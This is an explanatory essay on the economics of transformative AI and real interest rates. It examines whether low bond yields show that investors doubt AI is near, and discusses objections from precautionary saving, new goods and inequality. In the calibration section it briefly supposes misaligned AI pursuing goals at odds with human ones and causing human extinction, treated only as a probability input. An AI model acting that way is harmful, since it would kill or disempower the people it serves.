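# Could transformative AI lower interest rates? An objection to the argument of Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish

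## Why transformative AI is expected to raise real interest rates

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of when, or whether, it will arrive come from people who study AI. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked instead to investors in long-term government bonds. They argued that if those investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, because people who expect to become very rich or to die soon have little reason to save. Long-term real rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were making an enormous mistake.

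Several economists have since objected that transformative AI could push real rates down. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, the gains may go to people who save most of what they get, or the future may become riskier. If any of these effects is strong enough, low rates are poor evidence about what investors expect.

The original argument appeared in 2023 as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. That November, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, turned it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They retitled it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* in a December 2024 version and revised it again in June 2026, keeping the central claim throughout. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, summarises the 2026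 version as finding a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous one on the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds.

### Consumption smoothing and the rule for interest rates

A real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. A bond that pays 4% while prices rise by 3% has a real return of about 1%. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds (called TIPS in the US), whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are close to real interest rates.

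Growth affects this rate because people prefer steady consumption. An extra $100 matters more to someone in a year when they have little than in a year when they have plenty. In economists' terms, marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, falls as consumption rises. A person who expects to be richer next year therefore wants to consume more now, by saving less or borrowing, which economists call consumption smoothing. One person can do this easily, but a whole economy mostly can't, because next year's goods don't exist yet and every borrower needs a lender. The interest rate therefore rises until people are content to wait. In the Mercatus Center's 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin compared savings to apples, whose price goes up when fewer are on offer.

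The formal version is the Euler equation, the condition that a person who can lend or borrow freely is indifferent between consuming a little more now and a little more later. Write u′(C) for the marginal utility of consuming an amount C, β for the weight a person gives to next year relative to this one, and s for the chance of living that long. Lending one unit costs u′(C₀) today. It brings back 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁) to a lender who is still alive. Indifference then means

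u′(C₀) = β · s · (1 + r) · E[u′(C₁)],

where E stands for the average over possible futures. Now suppose that consumption grows at a known rate g, and that marginal utility falls with consumption at a speed set by a smoothing parameter θ, so that u′(C) = C^(−θ). Taking logarithms gives, to a close approximation, what economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg.

Here ρ collects impatience and the risk of death. (Readers who go to the originals should know that the post writes σ for θ, while the paper uses σ for its inverse.)

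Chow and colleagues worked an example with θ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that does what people want, gives 31%. With θ = 1, marginal utility is 1/C, so for a person who consumes 100 units this year and 130 next year, a unit next year is worth only 100/130 of a unit now. That person will not lend one unit for less than 1.30 in return, plus a little for impatience. In the data Chow and colleagues assembled, no real rate had ever passed 5%.

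The predicted rate depends on θ, and economists disagree considerably about its value. Chow and colleagues cite a range of 0.5 to 5, in the notation used here. Even if θ is 0.5, 30% growth implies a real interest rate of 16%. So if the rule holds, investors who expected such growth would not lend at 1 or 2% for any θ in that range.

Firms' demand for money also pushes real interest rates up. Companies that expect high returns from data centres borrow to build them, and they compete for the savings that remain. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates.

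### Why extinction has the same effect

The risk of death enters through ρ. Chow and colleagues imagine an even chance that humanity is extinct next year, with income otherwise unchanged. At a real rate of zero, borrowing $10 is a bargain, because the expected repayment is $5. The bargain disappears only at a rate of 100%, when the borrower owes $20 with probability one half. In the Euler equation, s is 0.5, so 1 + r has to be 2. Smaller risks raise the rate in proportion, and a 1% annual chance of extinction adds roughly one percentage point.

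Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found almost no direct evidence on extinction risk and interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the mechanism at the household level, but none of them measures an interest rate. The evidence from surveys on the fear of nuclear war is even less clear. Chow and colleagues wrote in their post that the surveys showed fearful people saving less, but in their paper that the surveys mostly showed the reverse.

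Because abundance and extinction both raise real interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred bonds to shares as a gauge of whether investors expect transformative AI. Shares in AI companies become worthless if everyone dies. If everyone gets rich, profits rise, but so does the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so share prices could rise or fall. The winning developer may also be a private company whose shares aren't publicly traded. A safe bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends only on how much people value having money when the bond pays out.

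### The 2023 calibration

The 31% figure assumes certainty. To allow for doubt about timing, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put probabilities into the Euler equation, treating the whole economy as one average household (a representative agent). They took the timelines from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. In 2022, her median date for transformative AI was 2040. Her smoothed forecast gave a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed that transformative AI, if it arrived, would have a 15% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals at odds with human ones, and that humanity would then die out. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. In the other 85% of cases, growth would jump to 30% a year. Without transformative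 AI, growth would stay at 1.8%.

With these inputs, the model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

The model thus overestimated the real interest rate even without AI, as such simple models are known to do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely mainly on the gap of about three percentage points between the two modelled rates. This gap varies a great deal with the timeline.

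| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The modelled rate hardly varies with the chance of misalignment, rising from 5.8% to 6.3% as that chance goes from 0% to 100%. A bond is worth nothing to its owner if it matures after extinction, and almost nothing if it matures after years of 30% growth, because the owner is already rich by then. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show more generally, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, that extinction and unlimited consumption have identical effects on bond prices in a representative-agent model.

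A better-than-even chance of such upheaval within thirty years adds only three points, while certainty of 30% growth adds 28, because the equation averages marginal utility, which is high in the futures where little changes. On the Cotra inputs, there is about a 37% chance that nothing transformative happens in thirty years, and those futures account for nearly nine-tenths of the bond's modelled value. The price of a safe bond therefore depends mostly on the futures in which people still need the money. An AI boom that left many people needing money would make safe bonds more valuable and so lower their yields.

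### What the authors infer from low rates

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long-term bond, long-term real rates would be high.
2. Long-term real rates are low.
3. So investors do not expect transformative AI within that time.
4. Either they are right, and transformative AI is probably far off, or they are wrong, and bonds are badly overpriced.

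Chow and colleagues leaned towards thinking that investors were right, because anyone who knew better could make a fortune. A rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of about $17 trillion of privately held US government debt by 12%, or roughly $2 trillion. A little over half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run. They therefore estimated that investors who expected transformative AI soon could make $1 trillion by betting against long bonds.

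Whether the second step still holds depends on current real rates. When Halperin checked on 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. That is well below the calibration's 5.9%, and even further below the rates implied by an even chance of transformative AI within a decade. But it is more than a percentage point above its level at the end of 2022, and the model adds about one point for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, which is plausible, though the level of the rate alone can't confirm it. He said in the interview that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that the bond market rules out only the extreme scenario on a short horizon.

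The objection is only to the first step of this argument, that transformative AI would raise real interest rates. If it can lower them instead, investors might correctly expect transformative AI and still accept a low return on safe bonds. Caleb Maresca argues for this possibility in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), using a model in which growth speeds up dramatically while the safe rate falls. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* explains that people who expect to be richer save less, while people who worry about their jobs save more. AI could plausibly have both effects.

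Chow and colleagues had partly acknowledged that their argument was open to this objection. In defending market efficiency, they cited the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 point that comparing a market price with the "correct" one tests both the market and the pricing model. A low real rate therefore counts against short timelines only if the model linking rates to timelines is sound.

The objection also applies only to AI that leaves people alive. Displaced workers and survivors of a catastrophe can save, but nobody saves for a date after human extinction. An investor who thought AI likely to kill everyone within thirty years would not want a 30-year bond at today's yield, and the arguments about jobs and inequality do not change that.

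### A separate dispute about central banks

In 2026, a more prominent argument about AI and interest rates concerned central banks. Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the US Federal Reserve, argues that the AI boom will allow significant rate cuts, but his colleagues were not so sure, according to *Will the AI boom lead to lower interest rates?* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE. The reasoning is that AI raises productivity, which holds down prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, calls this a widely held view and treats it as a short-run matter, separate from AI's long-run effect on the structure of the economy.

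Warsh's claim is about the short-term nominal rate that central banks set. If inflation falls from 3% to 1% and the central bank cuts its rate from 4% to 2%, the real rate stays at 1%. Central banks can influence real rates for a while because wages and prices adjust slowly, and during that time a real rate that is too high slows the economy. Over decades, prices adjust and expected growth helps to determine the real rate. If Chow and colleagues are right, faster long-run growth would raise the real rate that central banks must eventually match, which is a reason against lasting cuts. Whether Warsh gets his cuts therefore has little bearing on whether transformative AI would raise or lower a 30-year real yield.

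### How general is the rule?

In the post, Chow and colleagues wrote that both explosive growth and extinction risk would raise real rates under "every mainstream economic model". The introduction to their paper, ten months later, is nearly as sweeping, but the theory section is more careful. After going through several families of models, they conclude that growth raises real rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. They then name cases where growth might not raise rates. It could come with enough added risk, people could care about their consumption only relative to everyone else's, or a stream of new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Consumers might also fail to see the change coming, although far-sighted financial markets could make up for that. Inequality is a further complication, because the rate depends on the finances of whoever most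 wants to save. Andrews and Farboodi report that an appendix to the June 2026 revision still lists relative consumption, short-sighted consumers and new goods as exceptions. By contrast, a higher risk of death raises the rate in every model Chow and colleagues consider.

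## Precautionary saving, disaster risk and new goods

The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg, assumes that everyone knows how fast consumption will grow. Nobody knows how fast it would grow with transformative AI, and this uncertainty gives people a reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Such saving can lower interest rates even if AI affects everyone equally.

Chow and colleagues include it in their paper. Suppose that log growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var. The average of C^(−θ) then depends on both numbers, and the Euler equation becomes

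r = ρ + θg − (θ²/2)Var.

The last term is tiny in ordinary times. At θ = 2, it lowers the interest rate by less than 0.1 percentage points if growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, but by two percentage points if the standard deviation is ten.

The sign is negative because bad outcomes count for more than good ones. At θ = 1, a person whose consumption halves values an extra unit twice as much as before, while a person who becomes 30% richer values it only 23% less. At θ = 2, the figures are four times as much and 41% less. A safe bond pays both people the same amount, so the chance of becoming poor lowers its yield by more than a similar chance of becoming rich raises it.

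The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may increase precautionary saving for a while, which would lower the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, even as AI raises longer-run growth.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose ρ is 1% and everyone's consumption would certainly grow by 2% next year without AI. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of transformative AI. If it arrives, there is an 80% chance that everyone's consumption grows by 30% and a 20% chance that it halves.

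Expected growth rises from 2% to 3.2%, so the simple rule would predict a higher interest rate. But the Euler equation averages marginal utility. At θ = 1, that average is

0.90/1.02 + 0.08/1.30 + 0.02/0.50 = 0.984,

compared with 1/1.02 = 0.980 without AI. An extra unit next year has become slightly more valuable, and the one-year safe rate falls from 3.0% to 2.7%. At θ = 2 the fall is much larger, from 5.1% to 1.8%.

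| θ | 2% growth for certain | 10% chance of AI, bad case halves consumption | 10% chance of AI, bad case is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 1.8% | 10.7% |

The variance formula understates the effect at θ = 2, giving an interest rate of about 3.0% instead of 1.8%, because a small chance of losing half of everything is worse than a normally distributed risk with the same variance.

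The last column replaces the halving with extinction, and the rate rises at every θ. A bond is worth a great deal to someone who has lost half their consumption but nothing to someone who is dead. The risk of a survivable disaster therefore lowers interest rates, while the risk of extinction raises them, although people who worry about AI often speak of the two together. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, in which the median machine-learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The two outcomes in that answer would have opposite effects on today's bond prices if disempowered people were alive, poor and still able to collect on their bonds.

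Andrews and Farboodi note that disaster risk lowers safe rates when the asset still pays out in the bad state, so the effect depends on repayment. If the government repaid only half its debt after the disaster, the promised rate in the example would be 4.8% at θ = 1, well above the 3.0% without AI. Andrews and Farboodi also find that changing uncertainty explains little of the movement in yields around AI releases.

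### How bad would the disaster have to be?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish do not dispute this. In their original post they wrote that disaster risks "are thought to lower real rates due to precautionary savings", and their paper treats added risk as one of the exceptions to its rule. Their argument avoids the problem mainly because its definitions of aligned and unaligned AI exclude AI that makes people poorer without killing them.

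Chow and colleagues did test one gloomier future, in which the economy stagnates and grows at 0% from then on. Their spreadsheet lets users set the yearly chance of this. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about three without stagnation.

This is a mild test, because consumption stops growing but never falls. Even if stagnation began at once, people thirty years later would consume as much as they do today, about 41% less than with normal growth of 1.8% a year. The stagnation is also an alternative to AI rather than a result of it. So the test shows that a fair amount of general pessimism would not cancel the effect of AI on interest rates. It doesn't show what happens if AI itself might make people much poorer.

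A harsher version can be worked out with the same equation and the inputs of the 2023 calibration. If misaligned AI permanently halves consumption instead of killing everyone, and normal growth then resumes, the 30-year rate still rises, by about 1.7 percentage points at θ = 1 and a little under one point at θ = 2. If survivors lose three-quarters of their consumption, the rate rises by about 0.8 points at θ = 1 but falls by about two points at θ = 2.

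The halving lowered the rate in the one-year example but does not do so here because the horizon is longer. One year of 30% growth cuts marginal utility by less than a quarter, so a modest risk of disaster can outweigh it. After twenty years of such growth, the bond's payoff is worth almost nothing to its owner, and the risk of disaster has to make up for that even though disaster is fairly unlikely. For a long bond, disaster risk can plausibly shrink the predicted rise by a third or more, but to reverse it the disaster must be very deep or very likely, or θ must be high.

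The value of θ therefore matters. Chow and colleagues estimated it by comparing changes in real rates with changes in professional growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a 0.53-point rise in the real rate, which corresponds to a θ of about a half. With θ that small, the halving in the one-year example does not lower the rate.

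However, θ in these formulas governs both how much people want to smooth consumption over time, which the regressions measure, and how much they fear risk. Economists often separate the two with recursive preferences, which allow a person to respond weakly to expected growth and still save a lot against a disaster. The regressions therefore do not rule out a stronger precautionary effect than θ = 0.5 would suggest.

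### Chen's model of a survivable singularity

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper about the high prices of AI stocks, models a survivable disaster. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except a preface and most of an appendix. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. The household buys AI stocks as a partial hedge because they do well when a singularity happens. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI stocks trade at about 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the gap narrows.

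Chen reports no safe interest rate, but the household's Euler equation implies one. Chen sets risk aversion (θ) at 4, so a household that loses a quarter of its consumption values an extra unit about 3.2 times as much. With these values, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity with no extinction risk lowers the one-year safe rate by about 2.4 percentage points. More than two-thirds of singularities would have to lead to extinction to cancel this drop. The model's rate levels are not believable (the rate is nearly 13% even without AI), and a θ of 4 is near the top of the usual range. Still, losing much less than half of consumption can matter a great deal to people this averse to risk.

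In Chen's model, total consumption rises in every singularity that people survive. The household becomes poorer only because the owners of private AI companies take the gains. The model is therefore as much about unequal gains as about disaster, and it gives no reason to expect AI to make everyone poorer.

### New goods

Even if nothing goes wrong, AI could also hold rates down by creating new goods. The Ramsey rule treats growth as more of the same goods, which people value less as they get more of them. But growth also brings goods that nobody could buy before. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin repeated an example from the economist Philip Trammell. A rider in the Mongol Golden Horde with some extra money could buy little except another horse, while a much richer person today has far more to spend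 an extra dollar on. If AI brings cures for ageing or other valuable new goods, people might want to save for them.

Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, built this idea into a standard model of asset prices several years before the debate about AI. Consumers in the model like variety, so when they expect whole new groups of products, they expect extra money to be more useful later. They therefore save more, and the safe rate falls.

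In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker applied the point to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument. Decker's example was television, which has become cheaper and much better. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment later, so falling interest rates could be a sign that transformative AI is coming.

Better versions of existing goods are a weak basis for this conclusion, though. Suppose quality improves by a factor q, so that spending C gives the enjoyment of qC. The marginal utility of a dollar is then q^(1−θ) · C^(−θ). At θ = 1 the improvement doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, and above 1 it lowers that value, because the person is already well supplied. The case is weaker still for an inflation-linked bond, which pays out fewer dollars to the extent that official statistics count better quality as a fall in prices.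 Decker's argument works better for goods that meet a want nothing else meets.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example of that kind. An economy produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year, and there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy food. Then someone invents the string quartet. Performances grow by only 1% a year, and as food becomes more plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although everyone has as much food as before and music as well. Trammell does not discuss interest rates here, but if the Ramsey rule holds both before the invention and in the long run after it, the real rate ends up 4θ percentage points lower even though people are better off.

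This is awkward for Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who define aligned transformative AI as growth above 30%. Trammell thinks machines will probably be able to do everything people do, but gives even odds that GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate, partly because people may shift their spending to new, slower-growing goods. Low interest rates would be poor evidence against AI that changed life enormously while measured growth stayed modest.

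New goods could stop the real rate from rising without making it fall. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and growth of 2%, marginal utility declines by about 2% a year and the real rate is 3%. If AI brings fast growth but enough new goods to keep marginal utility declining at that pace, the rate stays at 3%. If new goods stop the decline altogether, the rate drops to 1%. It goes below 1% only if an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable each year, even as people get richer. Chow and colleagues describe the real rate as "unaffected" when new goods keep marginal utility high. An unaffected rate is enough to break the inference from low rates to long timelines, but Decker predicts falling rates, which require marginal utility to decline more slowly than before.

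History suggests that new goods are not usually that powerful. One commenter on Decker's post thought that new goods had considerably slowed the decline in marginal utility but had not reversed it, and expected most investors who foresaw an AI boom to expect the same in their own future. On that view, nobody can infer investors' beliefs directly from interest rates, but low rates are still some evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

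Halperin gave a similar answer on the Future of Life Institute podcast, though he called new goods one of the "two or three best arguments" against the thesis. Growth and real rates have tended to rise together across many countries, even as new products kept appearing. People whose incomes grow by 30% a year could probably afford life extension without having saved for it.

The historical record is limited evidence here. In the regressions on changes in expected growth, growth explains at most a tenth of the variation in real rates, and none of the countries grew at close to 30%. Halperin knew of no definitive study that distinguishes growth through new kinds of goods from growth through more of the old ones, and thought it "extremely plausible" that AI would favour the new kinds. Whether people would save for life extension depends on its price. A rich person has no need to save for it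 if it costs little, but even people with rapidly growing incomes might save if each extra decade is very expensive.

How much people value their consumption may also depend on what their neighbours consume, which economists call external habit. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues consider, people care only about the gap between their own consumption and the average. Growth that raises everyone's consumption equally then leaves marginal utility unchanged, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. If people care even partly about their own consumption for its own sake, rapid growth still raises the real rate.

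## Job losses, inequality and the savings of capital owners

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as one household, so it can't describe AI that makes some people rich and others poor. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish discussed this problem briefly in their 2023 post. If only a Silicon Valley elite expects to be very rich next year, they wrote, everyone else may still want to save, and interest rates may not move much. They accepted that inequality would dampen the rise in rates, but gave two reasons to think the effect would be limited. First, asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the newly rich, who want to consume more today, would have the most influence on prices. Second, growth above 30% a year would be impossible unless the benefits reached the whole economy.

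### Two groups and two interest rates

A hypothetical economy shows when the first reply works. Capital owners account for 40% of consumption, and AI will let them consume 20% more next year. Workers account for the other 60%, and their consumption will fall by 3%, so total consumption will grow by 6.2%. As before, θ = 1 and ρ = 1%.

Without trade between the two groups, owners would lend only at 21% or more, while workers would lend even at −2%. If both groups can borrow and lend freely, they trade until everyone's consumption grows by 6.2%, and the safe rate is about 7.2%. For every 100 units of total consumption, owners borrow about 2.6 units from workers this year and repay 2.8 next year. This rate is also the average of 21% and −2%, weighted by each group's consumption, much as Chow and colleagues suggested. With ordinary growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%, so AI raises it even though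 workers get poorer.

Suppose instead that owners cannot borrow against their future gains. Workers still want to save for the bad year ahead, but they have nobody to lend to, so the rate falls to about −2%, where they no longer want to save. Workers are now the marginal savers, meaning that their wish to save sets the safe rate. Owners would pay 10% for a loan, but this has no effect on the rate because they can't get one.

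Taken literally, the second case is hard to believe. Rich people can usually borrow more easily than anyone else. Owners who can't borrow can still sell government bonds or stop saving. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that his friends in AI labs "are not putting money in their 401k", an American retirement account. Private investors hold so much US government debt that selling bonds could easily raise 2.6% of one year's consumption. If the gains compounded for decades, though, owners would want to bring forward far more consumption than that.

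Owners may also be reluctant to borrow, because their gains are uncertain and they must repay the debt either way. Suppose an owner's consumption is equally likely to rise by 60% or fall by 20%, an average gain of 20%. At θ = 1, that owner would borrow only at rates below 7.7%, compared with 21% if a 20% gain were certain. So the rate could be well below 7.2% even if nobody faced a borrowing limit.

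### The marginal saver

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treat borrowing limits more formally in their paper. Chow and colleagues start from a 2015 benchmark by the economist Iván Werning, in which everyone simply consumes their own income, with no borrowing and no savings to draw on. People face personal risks, such as losing a job, but these risks don't change with the economy's total output. The Ramsey rule then becomes

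r = ρ + θg − γ₁,

where γ₁ is a positive number reflecting the personal risk that the marginal saver faces. This risk lowers the interest rate, but an extra point of growth raises the rate by as much as before.

Transformative AI could easily violate Werning's condition, because it may make jobs less secure while raising output. Suppose AI raises the consumption of nine workers in ten by 6% and cuts the tenth worker's by 40%, and nobody knows in advance who will lose. Average consumption rises by 1.4%. If workers could insure one another, the safe rate would be 2.4% at θ = 1. Without insurance it is −0.6%, even if the economy as a whole faces no risk, because every worker wants to save in case they are the one who loses.

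For personal risk that does vary with output, Chow and colleagues use a result from Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2018). With θ in place of their σ, it reads

r = ρ + (θ/γ₂)(C₁ − γ₃C₀) − γ₁.

C₀ and C₁ are total consumption this year and next. γ₂ is the percentage change in the marginal saver's income when total income rises by 1%, and γ₃ is the average of that percentage change across all groups, divided by γ₂. Chow and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, higher future consumption "unambiguously increases the real rate".

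That holds only if γ₂ is positive. If the marginal saver is a worker whose income falls as output rises, γ₂ is negative, and higher future consumption lowers the rate. In the two-group economy, workers lose about 0.5% for every 1% rise in the total, so γ₂ is about −0.5. (A direct calculation for this example multiplies growth by this number instead of dividing by it, but the sign is the same.) AI could also change who the marginal saver is, perhaps from a well-paid person who fears a worse year to someone who expects a machine to take their job.

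Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates rise with expected growth. But wages and output have usually grown together, so their regressions provide little evidence about how rates respond when wages lag behind output.

### Maresca's model of falling rates

*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, by the New York University economist Caleb Maresca, centres on this kind of inequality. In its model, AI can automate most human labour, and households differ. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, good news about AI shifts wealth towards households that hold risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Bond yields can then fall even though people expect the whole economy to grow faster.

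The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted Maresca's main results. In the baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule with θ = 1 and ρ = 1% would give a safe rate of 12%. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, widens from 6% to over 20%, so fast growth still brings high returns to shareholders but not to lenders.

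Such a wide gap can last only if something stops people from closing it. Owners could borrow at almost no interest and buy more shares, which would push up the safe rate. Workers who fear automation could buy shares in the companies that will replace them and receive part of the gains. Many workers have little to invest, and shares are risky, so some gap is plausible. But the easier it is for owners to borrow or for workers to buy shares, the less the safe rate should fall.

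Bond yields fall much less than the safe rate, declining only slightly at every maturity even if AI spreads very quickly. In Maresca's model, then, falling yields are not a strong sign that transformative AI is coming, and investors could expect it without moving yields much.

Bonds have no obvious replacement as a measure of what investors expect. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Halperin said he regularly looked for a market where people could bet on very fast GDP growth and had found none, which was partly why he and his co-authors turned to bonds. The best direct bet on AI he knew of was on whether a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

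### Does 30% growth require shared benefits?

Maresca's 11% growth is far below the 30% that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have in mind, so their second reply does not directly answer it. The difference matters a great deal once owners share some of the gains. In the earlier two-group economy, suppose that workers' own income falls by 3% a year for ten years, that by the tenth year owners give workers an amount equal to 5% of total consumption, and that workers are still the marginal savers.

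| Growth of total consumption | Transfer to workers | Workers' consumption after ten years (60 today) | Ten-year safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% or 30% | None | 44 | −2.0% |
| 11% | 5% of the total | 58 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 5% of the total | 113 | 7.6% |

At 30% growth, a modest transfer nearly doubles workers' consumption, and the safe rate rises well above its 3% level under ordinary growth. At 11% growth, the same transfer doesn't fully replace lost wages, and the safe rate stays below 1%. The second reply is therefore fairly strong for the extreme growth that Chow and colleagues define as transformative, but much weaker for growth that is still several times faster than rich countries are used to.

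Even with 30% growth, someone would have to arrange the transfer. Growth of 30% with shrinking wages is arithmetically possible, but it would require owners' consumption to rise by about 80% in the first year. The 2023 post ruled out such growth without economy-wide benefits, but Halperin was more cautious in 2026. He called redistribution "a really hard problem" and did not say what the policy should look like, though he said that with so large a bonanza "one hopes" institutions could give everyone a share.

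### Owners who prefer to save

The first reply assumes that people who expect to become rich will want to spend some of the money early. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes instead that rich people value wealth for its own sake, as well as for what it buys, and so save more as they get richer. The rich people in the model are capitalists who own all the capital, while workers own nothing and spend their wages. This saving behaviour follows earlier work by Ludwig Straub, in which richer households spend less of each extra dollar.

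Once the economy has settled down and consumption has stopped growing, the interest rate in the model is

r = ρ/(1 + κW),

where W is the capitalists' wealth and κ is the strength of their wish to hold it. (Caballero uses θ for κ.) If κ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they are. If κ is positive, wealth is itself a reward for saving, so capitalists accept less interest. For example, if ρ is 4% and W quadruples so that κW goes from 0.25 to 1, the rate falls from 3.2% to 2%. The formula never gives a rate below zero.

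AI increases the capitalists' wealth by doing work that people used to do. Workers' share of income falls, but their wages rise because firms also install more ordinary equipment for people to work with. Interest rates can therefore fall even if nobody is worse off, so the argument that transformative AI must benefit everyone does not answer this version of the objection. The argument that the newly rich dominate asset prices does not answer it either, because here the newly rich are the ones who want to save.

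The main weakness of this route, as an account of transformative AI, is that the lower rate comes after growth has ended. While the capitalists' consumption is still growing, each percentage point of growth adds a percentage point to the interest rate, as in the Ramsey rule with θ = 1. Rates also rise during the investment boom that leads to the richer economy. A 30-year bond bought early in the boom would cover both high-rate and low-rate years, so its yield could move either way.

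The boom might also fail. In Caballero's model, investors must stay too optimistic about AI long enough to pay for a great deal of new capital. If they lose their optimism too soon, the economy returns to where it began, with little AI and a higher interest rate than it was heading for. Caballero does not fit the model to data, so the model gives the direction of the long-run effect but not its size.

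### A race for wealth

More saving does not always mean lower interest rates on bonds. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, got the opposite result from the 2026 paper by assuming that people race to own capital before AI arrives. In the model, when AI arrives, it takes over all human work, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%, and the 64% of total income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that income depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour.

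Every household therefore wants extra capital. Bonds give no claim on AI labour, so households will hold them only if they pay enough interest to compensate. Maresca calculated first-year interest rates with and without the race, using dates for transformative AI based on Ajeya Cotra's estimates and on forecasts from the site Metaculus.

| Forecast | Race for capital? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
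|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

All households start identical and save the same amount, so the race leaves each with the same share of AI labour it would have had anyway. They also save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. This saving lowers the return on capital in production, even while the interest rate on bonds stays high.

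The result depends on the assumption that only capital counts in the race. If bonds counted equally, households would have no reason to demand extra interest on them, so bonds would pay the same as capital and the race would push both returns down. In practice, a household might sell its bonds and buy capital just before AI arrives, but only if it foresees the arrival and share prices have not already jumped. The size of the increase in bond yields from Maresca's race therefore depends on how suddenly people expect AI to arrive.

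The 2025 model's result also depends on its assumption that households are identical. Nobody in that model expects to be left without a share of the AI economy, whereas the savers who set the safe rate in the 2026 model expect to consume less.

Caballero also cites Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), who studied how automation raises the return to wealth and increases inequality. A higher return to wealth need not mean higher interest rates, because a bond yield measures only the return savers accept on a safe asset, while the return to wealth also includes the return on shares and businesses. In Maresca's 2026 model, that return rises to more than 20% while the safe rate falls.

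### Would spending collapse?

If AI moves income from people who spend most of it to people who save most of it, there could be too little spending to buy what the machines produce. A widely read essay that Citrini published in February 2026 imagined a spiral in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and companies respond by automating more. Output would keep rising while wages almost vanished. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin doubted that the economy would run out of spending. "Income equals output", he said, so the money that workers lose must go to somebody else.

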